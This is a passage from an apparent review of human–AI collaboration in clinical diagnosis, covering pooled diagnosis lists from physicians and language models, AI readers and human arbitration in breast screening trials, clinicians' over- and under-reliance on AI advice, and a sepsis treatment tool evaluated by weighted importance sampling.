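At a threshold of 0, the tool calls every case positive, so a positive from either clinician is enough. Economists who study organisations call this a polyarchy. At a threshold of 1, the tool calls no case positive, so both clinicians must agree on a positive, which is a hierarchy. Suppose each clinician has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, with independent errors. The polyarchy would find 96% of cancers but clear only 64% of healthy patients, and the hierarchy would find 64% and clear 96%. At a threshold between these extremes,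 the clinicians and a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity would together find 92.8% of cancers and clear 92.8% of healthy patients, because the lenient rule would usually apply to patients with cancer and the strict rule to patients without it.

In each of the six datasets, Berger and colleagues found at least one threshold at which the tree had more true positives and fewer false positives than the majority vote. Hospitals can also adjust the threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does. For example, a screening service that would rather recall healthy patients than miss tumours would set it low.

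The voting rule ignores how close a score is to the alert line. With the line at 0.50, Ruth's bleeding score of 0.48 counts as a vote against a bleed, just as a score of 0.02 would, and both radiologists would have to see a bleed before the rule reported one. With the line at 0.40, her score would count as a vote for a bleed, and one radiologist would be enough.

### Pooling ranked lists of diagnoses

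Many clinical questions have far more than two possible answers, and a judge's second choice can be useful. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians and five language models. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, and 40,762 lists that physicians had submitted there. They gave each model (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) the same text and asked for its five most likely diagnoses.

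Different judges may use different names for the same disease, so software first converts every entry to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then earns 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, multiplied by the weight of the judge who listed it. The pooled list ranks the diagnoses by their total points.

Suppose Ruth's doctor and two language models rank possible sources of her infection. A first choice scores the full weight of whoever made it, and a second choice scores half. The doctor, with a weight of 1, ranks endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining or valves) first and pneumonia second. One model, with a weight of 1.5, ranks pneumonia first and endocarditis second. The other, with a weight of 1.2, ranks a urinary infection first and endocarditis second. Endocarditis wins with 1 + 0.75 + 0.6, or 2.35. Pneumonia scores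 2.0 and the urinary infection 1.2. An unweighted vote on first choices would have been a three-way tie, and following only the highest-weighted model would have meant choosing pneumonia.

The weights come from past cases with known answers. Every judge starts at 1, and after each case the weight rises by

increase = own score × (number of judges − everyone's total score) / number of judges

The formula gives a judge the most credit for being right when the others are wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a judge who is the only one of four to be right gains 0.75. If all four are right, nobody gains anything. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had seen few or none of the training cases. Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. To set its own weights, a hospital would need a similar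 record of its judges' performance. Without one, it could use equal weights, which usually did somewhat worse in the study but still generally beat individual physicians and models.

### What pooling gained

Each of the five models did better with one physician added than alone, although four of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The physicians could help because they made different mistakes from the models. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place.

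For the best model, these figures imply that the right diagnosis was on at least one of the two lists in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone and 51% for the physician alone. This is the most the pair could achieve, since the pooling rule still has to rank the right diagnosis highly enough. Groups of five physicians were more useful than a single physician, listing the right diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model had missed.

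Pooling the five models with one another helped less. The combined list was more likely than any single model's to include the right diagnosis in its top five, but it put the right one first only about as often as the best model did. Wrong answers accumulate points in a pool when its members share them. The models tended to choose the same wrong answer, while physicians and models tended to choose different ones.

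It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a ward. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, which probably left out many common, straightforward ones. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound for clinical practice. They excluded cases with images and did not examine whether the pooled diagnosis would have led to better treatment. A written case also contains only what its author thought worth including. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) shows that GPT-5 and the smaller Gemma-4-31B solved many cases from a fraction of the text, which suggests that success on such cases may not require weighing all the evidence.

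However, the physicians and models in the study worked from the same text, so their lists could differ only through knowledge and reasoning. A doctor at the bedside also has other information, so a physician's list could be more valuable in a real pool than it was in the study.

### Does the gain survive with newer models?

The five models date from 2024 or earlier. In the study, adding physicians helped the worst model most and the best model least, which suggests that the gain would shrink with better models.

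The gap in accuracy between AI and physicians has since become very wide on some tests. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared the clinical AI system Doctorina with eight physicians on simulated primary-care cases. Doctorina's leading diagnosis matched the reference answer more often than the physicians' did in all five blocks of cases, by 10 to 46.7 percentage points. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Claude 3.7 did better than physicians on about 15 cases for every one on which it did worse. Giving a physician and such a model equal weight in a pool would put many right answers at risk for each wrong one it corrected.

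The image study also found low agreement between models and physicians, with kappas of 0.08 to 0.24, and presents this as a sign that they reason differently. But a large gap in accuracy alone lowers kappa. If one judge is right on 90% of cases and another on 50%, the kappa between their records of right and wrong answers cannot exceed 0.2, however similarly they reason. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that a physician can catch a strong model's errors.

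Theoretical work supports this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives when a person assisted by an AI outperforms either one alone. The more their information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability in which this is possible, and above a certain level of ability it is better to use the AI alone. The model describes people who receive advice and misuse some of it, so it applies less directly to pooling independent answers.

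Physicians' ideas can still help newer models. The trade-press summary *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study in which Lam and colleagues gave five models, including OpenAI's o1, physicians' lists of possible diagnoses for 35 hospital cases. Lists pooled from several physicians consistently improved the models' accuracy, but a single physician's list sometimes reduced it. Lopez and colleagues tested more recent models on 61 published cases. An expert's list made the models 20.4 points more likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis, and even the model that gained least, a version of Gemini 3 Pro, improved by 9.2 points. However, the expert's list always contained the right answer, and some of the gain came from models repeating it. The experiment also didn't measure how often a physician would have such a list.

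Showing the model the clinician's list of diagnoses also undermines the independence that pooling relies on. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 70 clinicians and a system based on GPT-4. In a sample of the AI's supposedly independent analyses, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already received the clinician's answers, compared with 3% when it went first. A hospital that wants to pool opinions should therefore get the model's answer before anyone types in a suspected diagnosis. Clinicians in the trial scored 82% to 85% with the AI and 75% without it, but the AI alone averaged 87%.

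Replacing the physicians with more models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually more accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

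People still know some things that current AI gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), also a non-medical study, groups of people working without AI were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. None of the methods the researchers tried consistently improved accuracy across tasks, because a rule has to identify when the people are right and the AI is wrong without knowing the answers.

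## Human arbitration between AI and radiologist in breast screening

Most of the tie-breaking results above came from simulations, in which researchers combined answers that people had given separately. Breast screening has real arbiters, and several teams have used an AI tool as one of the readers and recorded how the arbiters handled its opinions. Each study tested one tool alongside one or two people, so none shows how a panel would handle two tools that disagreed.

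### Double reading

The NHS Breast Screening Programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. In a process called double reading, two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader can see the first reader's decision at some centres but not at others.

Arbiters review some of the cases and make the final decision, because recalling a woman whenever one reader is suspicious would lead to needless tests for many healthy women. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers want to recall goes straight to the clinic. Others arbitrate every proposed recall, even when the readers agree.

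Arbitrating every proposed recall can prevent many of them. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, audited a breast unit in Bath that does this at a weekly meeting. Over 18 months the unit discussed 395 patients and decided not to recall 183 of them. Of the 212 it recalled, 51 had cancer. Only long follow-up of the other 183 could show whether the unit had missed any cancers among them.

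### Replacing the second reader

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 50,000 women from two London centres, most of whom had their mammograms in 2016, and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. They excluded 4,354 women whose images were unsuitable for the tool, for example because of breast implants or extra views, and 44 with inadequate records, leaving 45,602.

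The human arm of the study used the two readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, a tool made by Google replaced the second reader. Google staff were among the study's authors. Each centre's own rule determined which cases needed arbitration. Working in pairs, 22 accredited readers arbitrated all 8,732 of these cases afresh. They looked at the woman's current and previous mammograms before seeing the earlier opinions. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes that the tool had drawn around suspicious areas, but not its scores, so they could not tell marginal suspicions from strong ones.

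After arbitration, the AI arm had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% in the human arm. The study tested whether the AI arm was noninferior, meaning no worse than the human arm by more than a preset margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is generous for specificity, since a loss of 5 points would have more than doubled the number of healthy women recalled. But the AI arm's results were well within the margin. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better than the human arm.

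Arbitrations rose 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They rose 142% (from 891 to 2,158) at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, but only 22% (from 2,558 to 3,125) at the centre that arbitrated every recall. The second centre was already reviewing every case a human reader flagged, so the tool mainly added cases that it alone had flagged.

The human readers at the other centre had seldom disagreed, perhaps partly because they weren't independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion paper by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), reports that second readers at both centres could see the first reader's decision. The AI tool reads every mammogram without that information, so it cannot defer to a colleague.

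### What happened to the extra cancers

The sensitivities are low because the study counted cancers that the original screening did not find. That screening found 352 of the 723 cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which caused symptoms before the next screening was due, and 235 were next-round cancers, which readers found three years later. The table shows all three groups at each stage of the process, with numbers of women calculated from the published percentages.

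| Cancers | Human arm, flagged by either reader | Human arm, recalled after arbitration | AI arm, flagged by reader or tool | AI arm, recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening (352) | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
| Interval (136) | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Next-round (235) | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
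| All (723) | 403 (55.7%) | 347 (48.0%) | 473 (65.4%) | 356 (49.2%) |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had found 70 more cancers than the comparison arm. After arbitration, it had found nine more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

This matters when interpreting other studies because many stop before arbitration. Kelly and colleagues ran the same tool on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services and estimated that using it as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7%. They could only model which cancers would reach arbitration or the clinic. The equivalent gain in the table is 17% (473 against 403), and arbitration reduced it to under 3% (356 against 347).

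The original screening had led to a diagnosis in all 352 women in the top row, so any panel that considered them at the time must have recalled them. The new arbiters, given the same mammograms and opinions, dismissed 26 of them. The research setting may explain some of these dismissals, since no patient's care depended on the answer. Even so, whether a woman is recalled seems to depend partly on who arbitrates. The top row also slightly favours the human arm, because it includes only cancers that human readers had originally found.

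### The 93 cancers that arbiters dismissed

Arbitration dropped 117 cancers from the AI arm, and the tool had flagged 93 of them. It is tempting to count these as 93 mistakes by arbiters who should have trusted the AI. Warren and colleagues checked where the tool had drawn its boxes, using locations that experts had marked independently. For nine women there was no marked location. The other 84 divided as follows:

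- In 24, the tool marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it marked the cancer but also marked other areas.
- In 4, the woman had more than one cancer, and the tool marked one but not another.
- In 36, it did not mark the cancer in the right place.

Some women had a cancer, or would soon have one, but the AI tool drew its box around healthy tissue elsewhere. These flags counted as correct, although arbiters who dismissed the box had judged it correctly. A recall might still have helped if the extra imaging happened to reveal the real tumour, but it might equally have ended in false reassurance after checking the wrong spot. The tool flagged 27% of women with interval cancers and 29% of those with next-round cancers, but marked the right place in only 16% and 15%, respectively.

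The 24 clean hits are the cases most likely to be arbiter errors, but some of those tumours may have been too faint at the time for a person to see enough to justify a recall.

Several things probably made the arbiters sceptical. In the 93 cases, the tool had drawn an average of 1.27 false boxes per woman, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer, so a correct box often appeared alongside a wrong one. Previous mammograms were available in 75% of the 93 cases but in only about half of all the AI arm's arbitrations, and the readers knew that the tool doesn't use them. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so dismissing it is sensible, though sometimes wrong. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the tool was unreliable for women with earlier images, and 12 complained that it flagged calcifications (small deposits of calcium) too often.

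The arbiters overruled the tool's flags for 2,400 women, of whom 93 had cancer and 2,307 did not, so they were right in 96% of these cases. Had they accepted all of these flags, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer, or 48 for each one in whom the tool had marked a cancer correctly. Their actual recalls in the AI arm included about four healthy women for each woman with cancer. Accepting the flags would also have raised the overall recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%.

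So deferring to this tool would have been a bad rule. A better rule would need a way to tell which flags were likely to be correct, and the arbiters had little information for judging that. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, using earlier mammograms in the tool's predictions, and telling arbiters how their past cases turned out. Experience may also help, since only one of the 22 had used AI before. They had trained with a ten-minute video and 128 practice cases, 28 of them mainly to test the software.

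### How much reading time the tool saves

Warren and colleagues put the saving in reading time at 40%, on the assumption that one arbitration takes as much staff time as five ordinary readings. Their own counts give a lower figure:

human arm = 91,204 + 5 × 3,449 = 108,449 readings' worth of time

AI arm = 45,602 + 5 × 5,283 = 72,017

saving = (108,449 − 72,017) / 108,449 = 33.6%

The published 40% comes from dividing the same difference by 91,204, a total for the human arm that leaves out arbitration. The figures for the two centres, 36% and 44%, have the same problem and fall to 33% and 34% once corrected. The women whom the tool could not process would still need two human readers, and adding their readings to both arms lowers the overall saving to 31%.

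This agrees well with the results of Kelly and colleagues, whose baseline included both arbitration and unprocessed cases. In their simulation, ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitrations rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time fell by 32.1%.

The five-to-one ratio is uncertain because it comes from a study published in 2005, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a single reading took 25. Disputes with an AI may take longer. At ten to one, the saving in the London data would be 22%, and it would disappear only if an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a reading. Some saving therefore seems likely, but it may not help the staff who are short of time. In some services radiographers read mammograms but do not arbitrate, so the tool would reduce their work and add to that of radiologists, which could delay decisions.

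The operating threshold can quickly change all of this. Kelly and colleagues also ran the tool on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect care. They had set its thresholds using data from 2016. In the opening weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They then raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the tool's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. One service met the target (6.7% against 4.7%) and the other did not (10% against 4.7%).

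They attribute the problem partly to new equipment and partly to human readers having become more selective since 2016. In the older data, the recall rate was already 10.9% for images from a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. If a centre replaced its machines without adjusting the tool, its arbiters could have far more cases to review without finding more cancers.

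### Are arbiters harder on AI than on colleagues?

The London arbiters always knew which opinion came from the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge matters, using mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. They could see the first reader's marks and accept, reject or add to them, and their decision was final, so their role resembled an arbiter's. For each case, the study randomized whether the first reader was an AI tool or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. All marks appeared as identical boxes.

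| Readings | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI, then radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist alone (average) | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist, then radiologist | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The paper's abstract attributes the figures in the second row to the AI alone, but its results section shows that they describe the final decisions.

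Second readers raised accuracy by nearly 7 points when the AI read first and by half a point when a colleague did. The AI-first arrangement was still worse because the AI had raised so many false alarms. After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. They interpret this as a sign that second readers scrutinized the AI more closely.

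Another possible explanation is that the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its marks on benign macrocalcifications, coarse deposits that radiologists generally recognise at once, but only 21% of its marks on benign masses. Some of its marks enclosed only normal tissue. The statistical model compares wrong readings without matching them for difficulty.

Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a human raised the correction rate from 13.6% (60 of 440 readings) to 19.1% (84 of 440). These rates are shares of all readings, not of the first readers' errors, and they combine AI and human first readers. Disclosure may have made second readers more careful in general, so the comparison cannot show that knowing about the AI caused the increase.

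Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, but no correct marks by a human colleague. In six of the 13 cases, the second reader did not know the source of the mark, so some of the apparent distrust of AI may be a reaction to the kind of thing it marks. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres, and the AI's boxes may have fitted them badly. The sample was small, with far more cancers than in real screening, and the readers had no earlier mammograms.

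Evidence from live screening points more strongly to a double standard. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI tool read each mammogram, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports results from Karin Dembrower and colleagues' analysis of 54,991 women. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

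| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 cases discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The discussions led to a recall three times as often when only a radiologist had flagged the mammogram as when only the AI had. But women recalled on the AI's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on a radiologist's flag alone. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives a smaller relative gap for invasive cancers, at 13% for the AI's recalls and 3.07% for the radiologist's.

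That comparison alone doesn't prove bias, because a panel that accepts only the most convincing AI flags will find cancer in a high share of them. The last column is stronger evidence, since AI-only flags led to twice as many cancers per case discussed even though the panels dismissed 95% of them and could not find any cancers among those dismissals. Knowing how many they missed depends on the trial's analysis of interval cancers, which was still to come when AuntMinnie reported the results.

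In the lower rows, the panel usually sided with two radiologists who agreed with each other but not with the AI, and those radiologists were usually wrong. It sided less often with a radiologist and the AI when they agreed, though that pair was right ten times as often. This is what one would expect if radiologists tend to share false alarms, and it suggests that arbitration panels in general should give more weight to which readers agree than to how many do.

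### The AI as a third reader

A programme can also keep both human readers and add the AI. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this for 15,356 women at six German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI tool, Transpara, also scored it from 1 to 10, and a score of 10 sent the case to a consensus meeting of the two readers and a programme director, who could see the AI's output.

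The three readers together found 115 cancers, 10 of which only the AI had flagged. Adding the AI raised the number of cases discussed at the meetings from 1,403 to 2,264, and the number of women recalled from 689 to 838. That is 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each additional cancer. Of the 861 cases that only the AI had flagged, 712 did not lead to a recall. Longer follow-up is needed to know how many of these women had cancer.

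Nine of the 10 extra cancers were invasive, and all nine were luminal-A-like, a slow-growing type. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some might never have caused harm. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative tumours, which are often aggressive. These numbers are very small, but they are a reason for caution about removing a human reader. The researchers estimate that one radiologist and the AI would have found about 110 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, and would have sent 1,848 cases to the meeting.

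Some AI flags do not need review by a full panel. Lehnen and colleagues describe an earlier programme, by Ng and colleagues, in which a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged. Detection rose by 7% compared with ordinary double reading.

Researchers have also tested AI in the arbitration step. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI score to 2,257 mammograms that had led to a recall after human arbitration. Not recalling the lowest-scoring cases would have prevented 30.1% of the false alarms, but it would also have cut sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%, a loss of about 17 of the 305 cancers. The human arbiters in London also missed some cancers when they filtered out false alarms.

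### Letting the AI decide how many people read

In all these designs, the AI gives a reading that somebody must accept or overrule. The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, avoids most of that by using the AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Mammograms with a risk score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to consider before they decided.

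*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, half of whom had ordinary double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These sensitivities are not comparable with the London ones, which also count next-round cancers as misses. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, but the upper limit is within the trial's 20% margin, which shows noninferiority. The trial had earlier reported a 44.2% drop in reading workload, as Lehnen and colleagues note.

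MASAI is better evidence than any of the arbitration studies because it randomised real patients and followed them up. But it compared AI support with no AI, so it can't show whether radiologists do better when they see the AI's marks as they read or when the AI acts as a separate reader. The experiments on tie-breaking favoured independent opinions. In screening, though, arbiters often didn't believe the AI's independent opinion, and showing radiologists the marks earlier may partly avoid that problem.

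*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, is consistent with this. All the women had double reading, and 260,739 of them had readers with AI support. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was no higher. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so differences between the two groups of women may account for part of the gain.

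In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, AI could clear a mammogram without a radiologist. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the system automatically labelled low-risk examinations normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. *Nature Medicine* published the results in March 2026. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial failed to show that its recall rate was noninferior. Detection and recall rose with standard digital mammography but were stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture.

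A rule like Córdoba's leaves nothing to arbitrate for low-risk women, because only the AI reads their mammograms. In routine use, a cancer that the AI classified as low-risk would go undetected until it caused symptoms or the next screening found it. MASAI has one radiologist read every such case, which takes more time but lets a person disagree with the AI.

Averages across designs hide these differences. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies from 2017 to 2024 with 1.03 million screenings and found practically the same detection and recall rates with AI as with ordinary double reading. However, some of the studies used the AI as a second reader, others as a gatekeeper and others as an aid.

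The UK has chosen to test the design that depends most on arbitration. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites in which software replaces the second reader. This appears to be EDITH, which will compare several companies' tools. In an article by O'Hare for Imperial College London, Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist and co-author of both London papers, said the arbitration results would help EDITH decide how to handle women whom the AI flags but the human reader does not.

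## How clinicians weigh AI advice

Breast-screening arbiters often overruled an AI that was right, while doctors in other experiments have followed an AI that was wrong. The same person can do both with the same tool. Each experiment in this section gave clinicians a single source of advice, mostly on written cases or images. The results show how strongly one tool can influence a doctor's judgement, but they apply only indirectly to Ruth's doctor, who has four outputs to reconcile.

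### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing a tool's advice can then go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance means giving up a right answer when the advice is wrong. Under-reliance means failing to correct a wrong answer when the advice is right. Each has a rate:

over-reliance = right first answers abandoned / right first answers that met wrong advice

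under-reliance = wrong first answers left uncorrected / wrong first answers that met right advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected the data needed for both. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a language-model assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table was calculated from the published counts.

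| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When CORA's advice was wrong, the physicians abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers, an over-reliance rate of 35%. When its advice was right, they left 61 of their 171 wrong answers uncorrected, an under-reliance rate of 36%. The rates are almost the same, but under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers, because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong when it disagreed with the physicians. Physicians who accepted every answer from CORA would have scored 87.5%. If physicians relied on a weaker tool at the same rates, its advice could easily do more harm than good.

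In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used to compare AI advice with independent tie-breaking, people rejected correct advice more often than these physicians did and gave up fewer of their own correct answers.

Many experiments cannot produce these rates because participants see the advice from the start and never record an answer before seeing it. Researchers instead compare people who received correct advice with people who received wrong advice or none. This comparison can show that wrong advice does damage, but not which doctors changed their minds.

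### Experiments with wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but half the physicians believed they came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. Doctors' stated opinions of a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

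Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, as did 42% of the doctors in internal and emergency medicine. But nobody read the X-rays without advice, so these figures include doctors who would have missed both diagnoses anyway.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' accuracy without AI help in a 2023 study of 457 US clinicians judging cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* that accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below that baseline when the clinicians saw systematically biased AI predictions. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to recover the loss.

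The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. On those, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product did not exist, and a real tool might make fewer errors or more obvious ones, although real tools also earn trust through a run of good results.

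*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

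Physicians offered flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. After statistical adjustment, the gap in the reasoning score was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If those physicians did as well as the others on the remaining three, they scored an average of about 28 points lower on the cases with flawed advice. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did so.

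These figures compare bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without AI. The good advice may have raised the second group's scores, so the Jabbour study is better evidence that a bad tool can leave clinicians worse off than no tool.

### A sepsis tool that was weaker in complex cases

Some studies deliberately give doctors wrong AI advice to see how they respond. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* instead used a tool's own recommendations in cases that were difficult for the tool, and first measured how good those recommendations were.

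The tool divides a patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour periods. For each period, it finds the 100 most similar periods in other patients' records and groups them by treatment. There are 12 possible treatments, combining four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic) with three about vasopressors (none, one, or several). The tool then recommends the treatment whose recipients had the lowest in-hospital death rate.

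The researchers could not treat past patients again on the tool's advice, so they estimated the results from the records of 6,928 patients whom the tool had not seen in training. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient's history a weight:

weight = probability of the treatments given under the tool's policy / probability of the same treatments under the doctors' policy

The evaluation gives heavy weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the tool would have recommended, and little weight to the rest. Each patient's history is scored plus 15 if the patient survived to leave hospital and minus 15 if the patient died, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure during the stay. The difference between the weighted average score and the average under the doctors' actual decisions estimates the gain from following the tool.

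| Patients | Number | Tool's score minus doctors' score | Difference from all other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | +2.97 | |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | +2.37 | −0.14 |
| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 | −4.78 |
| Widely differing plausible treatments | 2,767 | −1.43 | −4.83 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 | −6.00 |

Overall, the tool did significantly better than the doctors. Its advantage held among the sickest patients but disappeared in the three groups with more complicated problems. The drop was statistically significant in the last two rows. The study did not show that the tool was worse than the doctors in any group, since the uncertainty ranges for all three negative scores include zero.

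The way the tool ranks treatments may explain part of this. When doctors have tried many different treatments, a hundred similar periods spread over 12 options leave about eight for each on average, too few for a reliable death rate. Doctors also tend to reduce vasopressors when a patient is recovering, so low doses are associated with survival even where they did not cause it. One screen from the study recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors because similar patients treated this way were the least likely to die. The tool compares patients with similar organ-failure scores, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The same weakness could affect the estimates in the table, because the records do not contain everything the doctors knew.

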